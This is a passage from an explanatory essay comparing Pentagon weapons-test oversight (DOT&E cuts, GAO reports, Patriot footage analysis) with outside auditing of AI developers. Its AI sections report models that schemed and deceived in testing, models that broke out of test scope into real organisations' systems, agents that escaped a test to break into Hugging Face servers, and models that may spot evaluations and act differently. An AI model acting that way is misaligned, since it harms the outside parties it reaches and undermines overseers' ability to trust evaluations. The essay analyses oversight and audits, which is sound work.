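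The Pentagon can also limit what GAO publishes. Censors deleted the Tomahawk's hit rate from the public Desert Storm report because it was classified. In 2026 the Pentagon blocked a report that was not classified. American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report* reports that officials said GAO's annual review of the F-35, dated 25 June, contained "controlled unclassified information", a label for unclassified material the government wants to protect. They did not identify the information. In a statement quoted in MiGFlug's *Pentagon Buries Its Own F-35 Report Card*, GAO said this had never happened to one of its acquisition reviews.

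The label is easy to apply. Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, recalls in POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) that when he worked as a defence contractor, the general guidance was "when in doubt, mark it as CUI".

### What the law lets DOT&E do

Operational tests had some independence before DOT&E existed. As the National Academies recount, a 1971 law required the Pentagon to report test results to Congress, and the services then set up test commands separate from the offices that developed weapons. But these commands reported to the head of their own service, who might have committed money to the weapon. In September 1983, after several weapons had reached troops or production without adequate testing, Congress created DOT&E to add a reviewer from outside the services. The Senate had backed the idea 91 to 5.

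The services still run the tests, but DOT&E approves the plans, observes, and writes its own judgement of the results. PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces the law on the office, including amendments made in December 2025. The president appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent and must ignore party affiliation. The president can dismiss the director at any time but has to give Congress the reasons, so the director has less protection than the head of GAO. The office has a separate line in the Pentagon's budget that Congress can see. The law requires "sufficient professional staff" but sets no number.

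The director can access any Pentagon record he or she considers necessary, including the data behind computer simulations, and can send observers to any operational test.

The rules for the tests themselves are in the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the federal law on the armed forces. For a major weapons programme, they work as follows:

- The director must approve the test plan in writing, including the money set aside for it, before testing starts.
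- The director decides how many units of the weapon the service buys for testing.
- The manufacturer's employees may not take part, except in jobs they would also do in combat.
- Companies that helped develop the weapon may not help to set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance.
- Computer modelling alone does not count as an operational test.

Raytheon's part in assessing its own Patriot missile shows why Congress might want rules limiting contractors' role in operational tests. Those rules didn't apply to the Patriot assessment because the Army was studying combat, not an operational test. A weapons programme pays for its own operational tests, much as the factories in Gujarat paid for their own audits. But the programme can't choose a more lenient test director, and the director's control over the test budget makes it harder for the programme to save money by running a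 weak test.

After the tests, the director reports whether they were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive the report in "precisely the same form" as the defense secretary receives it. The secretary may add comments but cannot edit it. The director can also speak to the secretary without anyone's permission.

A major weapons programme cannot move beyond a small initial production run until the service has finished the tests and Congress has received a report from the director of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. The report does not have to be favourable, and the Pentagon may buy a weapon that the director has called ineffective. CBS News therefore overstates the office's power in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* when it says that no weapon can go into full production without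 the office's "signoff". The director's nearest thing to a veto is refusing to approve a test plan, which delays the tests and therefore full production.

An unfavourable report can still end a programme if someone with authority acts on it, as Caspar Weinberger did when he cancelled the Sergeant York gun. William LaPlante, who ran weapons buying under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon's test office was "the hammer" that made the services test properly (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). He said its power came largely from its annual report, because the press covers it and Congress pays attention.

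### The live-fire law

Congress passed a separate law on live-fire testing in October 1986, after the dispute over the Bradley armoured vehicle. Under the current U.S. Code, a major system designed to protect its users cannot go into full production until testers have fired at it with the munitions it is likely to face in combat. The vehicle must be "configured for combat", which the law defines as carrying all the fuel, explosives and other dangerous materials it would normally carry, so a test with water in the fuel tanks would not qualify. Large missile and munitions programmes must also show that their weapons can destroy realistic targets.

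The testing has to come early enough for engineers to correct the design before full production. The defense secretary can waive the full test if it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must certify this to Congress and explain how the Pentagon will evaluate the system instead. The president can suspend the law in wartime.

Congress added live-fire monitoring to the DOT&E director's duties only in 1994, according to the amendments listed in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says that Congress put DOT&E in charge of live-fire testing in 1986, but the original law gave that duty to the defense secretary.

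### Hegseth's case for cutting the office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, and to end all contractor support within a week. His memo said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, about four-fifths of the office's cost. In a speech that November he described his wider approach: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he thought waiting for new weapons put troops in more danger than receiving less thoroughly tested ones.

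He had a real problem to solve. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, up from about 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who supports DOT&E, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was valuable but burdensome, that its scope had grown over the years, and that "scaling it back might make some sense".

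But testing probably does not cause most of the delay. Programmes often blame problems found in tests, but GAO says they start with unrealistic plans, which tests later expose. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* also mentions independent assessments that found the testing caused no undue delay or expense. Cutting tests would save time if a weapon works, but would leave troops to discover the faults if it doesn't.

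Greg Zacharias, DOT&E's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, predicted that the office would "unquestionably fail" at its mission. "No testers, no failures," he said. Robert Behler, who led the office in Trump's first term, doubted that 30 people could do all the work the law required. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said the cuts would effectively reverse a policy set by Congress.

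Some critics suspected another motive. In *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, Albon (2025) reported that sources told her the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome had at least partly triggered the cuts. Golden Dome is a planned US missile-defence system and one of the administration's most expensive projects. Hegseth's memo gave only the official reasons, and there is too little public evidence to settle the question.

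### What the office lost

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts the office's authorised civilian posts by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
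| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The same GAO report elsewhere puts the number of posts before the cut at 126. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of those posts were filled. GAO does not explain the difference in its table. By January 2026 the office had lost about half of its authorised civilian posts by one count and nearly two-thirds by the other. Space and cyber had regained much of their staffing, but land warfare had only about a quarter of its former posts.

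The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. GAO found that some of the removed programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the cuts do not account for every removal. In other cases DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft was among the programmes removed, according to *Follow up letter to the Department of Defense on weapons testing*, from Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office.

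Work per person increased even though the list of programmes was shorter. There were about 3.0 programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts and 3.8 afterwards. If the starting figure is 126 posts instead of 89, the increase is from 2.1 to 3.8. These ratios leave out the contractors, who had done much of the technical work. Air & Space Forces Magazine put their number at between 100 and 200.

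The action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They named electronic warfare as one gap and said that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". People in an office that has just lost most of its staff have a reason to say that the cuts did harm, but the numbers of posts and programmes do not depend on their opinion. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points out that GAO identified a risk and did not confirm any case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault. This is weak reassurance, because the office now has fewer people to detect faults.

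The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, supplied many of DOT&E's analysts and managed the Pentagon's raw test data. When work on its contract stopped, the office's staff lost access to that data for about two months. The director had a legal right to see every record, but this was of limited use while the institute was not being paid to provide them. The reorganisation also reduced the office's secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

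The office also lost standing. Its deputy directors had been senior executives with roughly the rank of a two-star general, which helped them when they disagreed with the services. Hegseth's order removed those positions, and lower-ranking action officers took on the deputies' work on top of their own.

### Programmes that can avoid the tests

The Pentagon now develops many weapons through the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track that skips some of the usual steps. The testing laws do not name these programmes. In fiscal year 2024 DOT&E received $10.6 million to oversee more of them, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 such programmes. Action officers told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

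The law's definition of a major programme includes any the director designates, so the director appears able to apply the rules for test plans and reports to a fast-track programme. But each designation adds work for a smaller staff and may start an argument with a service that chose the fast track to save time. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of fast-track programmes.

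In the defence law of 18 December 2025, Congress had already responded to the cuts. The law required the defence secretary to request enough money for the director's duties and allowed the director to hire research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. Until the end of September 2027, it also barred the secretary from shrinking seven test programmes, including one on cyber security and one on aircraft survivability, unless he first sent Congress a plan and waited 30 days. The director's annual report must now assess the command system for national missile defence, which brings at least part of Golden Dome under review.

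The law did not restore the lost posts. It also put a new duty at the top of the director's list, to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. The secretary could cite that duty if he wanted a test shortened. In a separate provision, Congress gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected its work. The office had not reported by May 2026. The administration's budget proposal for 2027 would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

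### The withdrawn reports

On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. The office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. The Pentagon moved the reports to a site that requires a military access card, saying that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences.

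AI has made it much easier to combine facts that are harmless separately but can be revealing together, so the concern is reasonable for future reports. It is a poor reason to hide the old ones, which anyone could have copied over many years. The removal was also incomplete, since POGO found many of the files still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August for anyone who knew their addresses. POGO has also published its own archive.

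The removal also appears to be illegal. One law requires the director to give Congress a version of each annual report that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls", and another requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. Congress added the wording about controls in 2022, after the Pentagon under President Biden planned to withhold some unclassified details from the public report. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and answer 26 questions by 26 August. Defense News reported on 31 August that the collection still required an access card.

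### Which losses mattered most

Hegseth's order left the DOT&E director's legal powers intact, including the powers to reject a test plan, demand any record and send Congress an unedited report. The greatest damage came from the loss of staff and contractors, because the director can do little with those powers without people who have the time and knowledge to use them. The law had let the Pentagon decide the size of the staff that was supposed to check it. The Pentagon has no such control over GAO's staff, and GAO was able to audit the cuts. A minimum staff size set by law, or a budget that the defense secretary could not reduce, would have protected DOT&E better than the law's requirement for "sufficient" staff.

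The shorter oversight list probably did the next most harm. Congress can question a bad DOT&E report, but if a weapon is not on the list, there may be no report, and Congress may not notice that one is missing. Choosing programmes for oversight by automatic rules, for example based on cost, would make it harder to drop an awkward one.

Control of the data ranks third among the weaknesses because the interruption lasted only about two months, but it would be the cheapest to fix. GAO suggested that the Pentagon could keep its own test data instead of relying on a store that a contractor manages.

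Losing public access to the reports has done less harm so far, because Congress still receives them and copies of the old ones survive. The harm could grow if new reports can be read only with the access card, since outside experts could no longer compare the Pentagon's claims with its own test results. A Pentagon official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether new reports will be restricted this way. The next annual report is due by 31 January 2027.

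## Who can check an AI developer's claims in late 2026

DOT&E kept its legal powers after the 2025 cuts but lost most of the staff who used them. Organisations that check AI developers tend to lack such powers instead. Several have expert staff, but nearly all of them can see a developer's internal records only if the developer agrees.

The access needed to check a developer's claim depends on the claim. Anyone can pay to use a model that a company sells and repeat the test behind its advertised coding score. But to check a company's claim that its models are unlikely to sabotage its own research, an outsider needs the company's logs, its unreleased models and time with its staff.

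### Testing what anyone can buy

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models' performance, speed and price, mostly test models after release, through the same paid API as other customers. They choose the tests and settings, and they can publish without asking the developer. Epoch AI found that the released o3 scored about 10 percent on FrontierMath, after OpenAI had announced 25 percent.

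These testers can't see what went into a model's training, how many versions the developer tried, or which results it didn't publish. They can write new problems to avoid contamination, but they have to send those problems to the developer's computers unless they can run the model on their own.

Epoch AI gets its funding largely from grants but also does commissioned work, such as FrontierMath for OpenAI. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and private testing, and its customers include AI companies. A bad result from either has no official consequence, though it may reduce the developer's sales.

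### Evaluators who need an invitation

METR and Apollo Research, a British organisation that looks for deception and hidden aims in AI models, often test models before release or examine a developer's internal evidence. They need the developer's consent to do this. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published the advice in its safety report, said further training had largely corrected the problem, and released a later version. Anthropic seems to have heeded Apollo's advice, but the decision was entirely its own.

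METR has done several such reviews for Anthropic, on varying terms. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) argued that assessing a whole company periodically was more promising than assessing one model on its release day. A dangerous model can do harm inside the company long before customers see it.

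According to the Japanese article *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access*, by Akinai (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a six-person METR team almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic also gave the team computers and office space, and cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed such arrangements for every leading developer and compared them with regulators' practice of placing supervisors in banks.

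*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, who work for the government. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It has about 35 staff, compared with thousands at Anthropic.

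The point about authority is correct, but the bank comparison is overstated. METR's social ties to Anthropic are a good reason to check its reasoning closely, but they don't show that its findings are lenient. METR has repeatedly said in public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Readers still can't know whether an evaluator with no friends at the company would have been harsher.

An invited evaluator can be useful even before it finds anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that while staff were gathering material for the evaluator METR, they found a fourth incident in records the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481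 million records and found nothing else as serious. However, Claude did the second stage of that search, reading the 9.2 million records that a first scan had flagged. An auditor would want people to recheck a sample of the records Claude cleared.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the US Department of Commerce. Taxpayers fund both, so neither needs a developer's money. But both have relied mainly on voluntary agreements to get access to models before release.

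In 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI published its report on 4 August, and in October Anthropic published its own analysis alongside a further one from AISI. AISI and Anthropic examined the same behaviour separately, as the US Army and an outside team could have done with the Patriot engagements.

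Nine out of 43 runs is 21 percent, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. The rate also depends on the test conditions. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models, so a customer's version would probably have behaved this way less often. Removing the safeguards was the right choice for testing what the model itself is inclined to do.

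An older case, CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, shows that a government's figure can differ from a developer's. DeepSeek had reported that its V3.1 model solved 66 percent of SWE-bench Verified, while CAISI measured about 55 percent. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could run them on its own machines without asking the company.

Much of the gap between DeepSeek's announced score and CAISI's lower one probably came from the test set-up, since DeepSeek had used its own internal scaffold and CAISI used a different one. The Commerce Department promotes American AI, so it had an interest in finding that DeepSeek had exaggerated, but CAISI also scored OpenAI's GPT-5 well below the 74.9 percent that OpenAI had announced. CAISI's figures are better for comparing the models with each other than for judging whether either company had inflated its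 score.

The arrangements compare as follows:

| | Benchmark testers | Invited evaluators | Government bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Grants, subscriptions and commissions, some from AI companies | Varies. METR takes donations and free model use, but no cash from AI companies | Taxpayers |
| Access | Mostly released models | Whatever the developer grants, from one document to nearly an employee's access | Released models, and others by agreement |
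| Who chooses the test | The tester | The evaluator, within the agreed scope | The government body, within any agreement |
| Who may publish | The tester | The evaluator, often after the developer has removed confidential material | The government body, subject to any agreement and to secrecy rules |
| After a bad result | Bad publicity and perhaps lost sales | The developer decides what to do | No automatic bar on release, though ministers or regulators may act |

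### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave METR a claim to check that no outsider could have tested by buying access to a model. The 186-page report covers February to July 2026. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous rating was "very low".

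Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims. According to some, the models are unlikely to have strong skills that they could use covertly. According to others, severe, hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, judging from earlier models, the training process and Anthropic's own tests. Others rely on safeguards, such as automated monitoring of what models do inside the company, to catch or limit the harm if a model misbehaves. One of the remaining claims is that Anthropic has thought of the important ways things could go wrong.

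*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) presents METR's assessment, published on 20 October, which the reviewers called "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the wider access that Anthropic announced that month, so they could assess Anthropic's argument but not check the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made small corrections after Anthropic commented and changed none of its conclusions.

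METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

These two judgements are consistent, because a reviewer can agree that a model is unlikely to cause harm when it lacks certain skills and still think its safeguards are weak. But if the models were safe mainly because they lacked those skills, each more capable model needs a new safety argument, whereas a proven safeguard might have carried over to the next one.

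Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This weakens the rating more than any single error would, because a "low" result is little evidence of low risk if the assessment would usually return "low" even when the risk was higher. An auditor therefore has to ask what an assessment would have found if the claim had been false.

The public version of the risk report left out some examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can read that the omitted examples were unfavourable, but can't judge how unfavourable. Readers of the first Patriot studies had less information than this, and GAO usually provides more.

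In an earlier report, from February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, changed its mind.

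METR published two more reports on 5 November, after getting much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up that research. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were cuts and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

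Anthropic cut nothing from the review based on one document, but a great deal from the assessment based on extensive access. This is to be expected, since an evaluator who sees more confidential information has more to leave out. Deeper access makes the evaluator's judgement better informed, but readers may have to trust more conclusions they can't check.

### The proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*

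By January 2026 a large group of researchers had drawn up a plan for a more regular system of audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The lead organisation was AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and contributors included people from METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI. Some of these organisations could gain work if the plan succeeded, which is a reason to read their case for more auditing with care.

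One definition of a frontier AI audit is "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with checks of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" here means no more than about a year behind the best systems. The definition does not cover ordinary advertising claims, so a misleading coding score would usually fall outside such an audit unless it affected safety or security.

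The plan grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues described this level as the peak of practice at the time and recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI. They wanted the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which requires more non-public information, depends less on the company's word and covers the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything important. Nobody yet knows how to achieve AAL-3 or AAL-4 in practice.

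A scale like this would help readers because "independently reviewed" can describe very different amounts of checking. The phrase fits both METR's October review, which was based on one document, and its November assessment. The newer arrangement, with staff inside the company, seems closer to AAL-2.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to the models' internals, the training process, computing power use and records of safety decisions, and to interview staff. How much access they get would depend on the audit's scope and level. Auditors should choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's. They should also state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding should lapse when those conditions change.

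Developers' most obvious objection is that audits could leak secrets, such as training methods that could help a rival or security details that could help a thief. The plan would let a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality agreements, or have AI systems summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, and the public would receive a shortened one. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and possible buyers, so the need for secrecy doesn't rule out audits, but it does limit what the public can check, as METR's November report shows.

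A thorough audit takes months of work by scarce experts, which would burden a small developer more than a large one. If the developer pays, the auditor also has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose financial ties, setting standard terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and imposing a waiting period on people moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having developers pay their auditors. The trial in Gujarat had already tested one alternative, paying randomly assigned auditors from a common fund, but only as part of a package of changes.

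The shortage of auditors may be the hardest obstacle. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. If METR put six people into each, it would need 36, about its whole staff. Rapid growth could fill the gap with auditors who only complete checklists. The plan therefore includes an accreditation scheme and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants in the United States.

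Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She worked on METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. She argues that developers' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants outsiders to focus on producing new evidence and to publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can also judge how good the evaluators are.

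Cotra is probably right about that kind of risk, but many other claims are specific enough to audit now, such as how many versions a company tested, what its monitoring caught, or whether a safeguard was switched on. The earlier METR review found the miscounted survey answer through this kind of check.

### What the rules require

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that included independent audits. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to appoint in-house teams and outside auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task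 force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the labs' promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The published commitments do not yet settle the auditor's access or right to publish, and the companies will hire their own auditors, much as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid theirs.

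European and Californian rules have more legal force behind them, but they ask for different things:

| Rule | Legal force | What it requires of outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the AI Act | Have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, with some exceptions |
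| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | State law with civil penalties | Publish how the company uses outside assessors, and how far they were involved with a new model |

The EU code is the most specific of the three about testing. Developers that sign its safety chapter must run their own tests and also give outside evaluators enough access, information and time. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find anyone qualified. The second exception may matter a good deal while evaluators are scarce. The underlying law, the AI Act as passed in 2024, lets the European Commission demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, with enforcement from August 2026. On paper, these powers are the closest equivalent in AI to DOT&E's right to see the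 records.

SB 53 places its fullest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The law does not require them to hire an auditor, and a company could apparently comply by reporting that it had used none. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An outside review could become important evidence in a dispute over such a statement.

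None of the three is mainly about advertised performance. They pose little risk to a developer that picks the best of 27 versions for a leaderboard, and they leave rivals, customers and benchmark testers to check such claims.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of it.

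Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, argued that Korbak had tried to follow policies the company was still working out during the investigation. The three feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to restrict auditors' access. They asked the company to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's.

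The other two had different explanations. Wang was told she was dismissed for reading an executive's email. She replied that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been discussing with people at other companies how to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests.

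OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

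The accounts of Korbak's case may conflict less than they seem to. He could have shared something with METR that he thought the job required and his managers thought the policy forbade. Outsiders can't tell who was right without seeing the policy and the messages. Either way, other employees who aren't sure what an auditor may see now have a strong reason to share less. A written list of what staff may show an evaluator, agreed before the work starts, would protect both sides. Pentagon employees have less need to guess, because the law settles what DOT&E may see.

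### Where the comparison with weapons fails

A weapon can stay in service for decades, so GAO's findings on Desert Storm were still useful five years after the war. AI models change within months. METR's verdict on Anthropic's models of 15 July appeared almost four months later, when readers wanted to know about newer ones. Slow audits can still test whether a company's methods and records are sound, because these change less often than its models. A short check of each model at release, plus a deeper check of the company once or twice a year, would make more sense than a single thorough report.

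An AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may notice evaluations more often than it believes. Like weapons testers, AI testers have to worry about people who prepare too carefully for a test, but also about the system itself, because an AI model, unlike a Patriot missile, may respond to being watched.

In other ways, AI claims are easier to check than missile claims. Only a few governments could fire a Patriot, and each shot was expensive. Thousands of programmers can try a new model on the day of its release, which is why Sakana's kernel claims were refuted in about a day. An official tester with DOT&E's powers would add little to what customers already find out about such products. It would be most useful for checking training records, unpublished results and models that a company uses only internally,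 which customers can't see.

An AI developer also has millions of customers, most of whom could not ask for its records and would not know what to do with them. The Pentagon, by contrast, buys nearly all of America's major weapons with money from Congress, so a law can make full production wait for a test report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits for the AI they buy and settle which AI risks insurers must cover. Even without a new law, a large customer can refuse to sign a contract until an auditor it trusts has seen the tests.

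## Weighing an audit that is itself disputed

Auditors and outside critics also make mistakes, and the people they criticise are usually quick to say so. Readers then have to work out which objections would change the corrected figure and which concern only the lesson someone drew from it. The longest such dispute in the weapons cases is about television footage of the Patriot missile.

In April 1992, Postol told Congress that Patriot's success rate could have been far below 10 percent, and possibly zero (*Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War*, 1992). His evidence was news footage of about 30 percent of the engagements, in which he counted roughly 25 misses and one clear hit, perhaps on a fuel tank. In one film from Riyadh, a Patriot exploded hundreds of metres behind a Scud. A second then exploded at a piece of wreckage 50 to 70 metres from the warhead.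 The warhead flew on and blew up on the ground about 11 seconds later.

Postol also calculated how likely one hit in 26 attempts would be if the Army's claimed 80 percent success rate in Saudi Arabia were true. If crews fired three Patriots at each Scud, each Patriot needed a 42 percent chance of hitting, because all three would then miss about 20 percent of the time. The chance of one hit in 26 attempts would be less than one in 60,000. If the true success rate were 40 percent, the chance would be about one in 17. The footage was therefore much stronger evidence against the Army's figure than against a modest success rate, though the calculation assumed that the camera crews had filmed a random sample.

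### Measuring a miss on a news film

News footage was too coarse to show directly whether a Patriot had destroyed a Scud's warhead. A news camera took 30 pictures a second, so a Scud falling at two kilometres per second moved almost 70 metres between pictures. A Patriot had to explode within five to ten metres to have a good chance of destroying the warhead.

Peter Zimmerman argued at the same hearing that the television footage was also misleading. A Patriot has to explode slightly in front of a Scud to hit it with its pellets. By the next frame, the Scud has flown past the explosion, so the fireball appears behind it. "Television will always show the Patriot detonating behind the Scud," he said, according to the House Committee on Government Operations.

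This is true, but Lewis and Postol accounted for it by measuring distances in steps, where one step is how far the Scud moved from one picture to the next. A successful explosion can appear at most about one step behind the warhead, so they counted an attempt as a clear miss only if the fireball was at least three steps away. If the fireball appears *N* steps away, the true distance at the moment of the explosion was at least *N* − 1 steps. Viewing the Scud's path at an angle makes the steps look shorter, but it shortens the apparent miss distance by the same proportion if the miss lies along that path.

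In one example, the fireball was six millimetres from the Scud on the screen, and the Scud moved about 0.7 millimetres from one picture to the next. The gap was about nine of these steps, so the Patriot missed by at least eight, or more than 500 metres at the speed above. No attempt was borderline, because the fireball always either covered the warhead or was at least three steps away.

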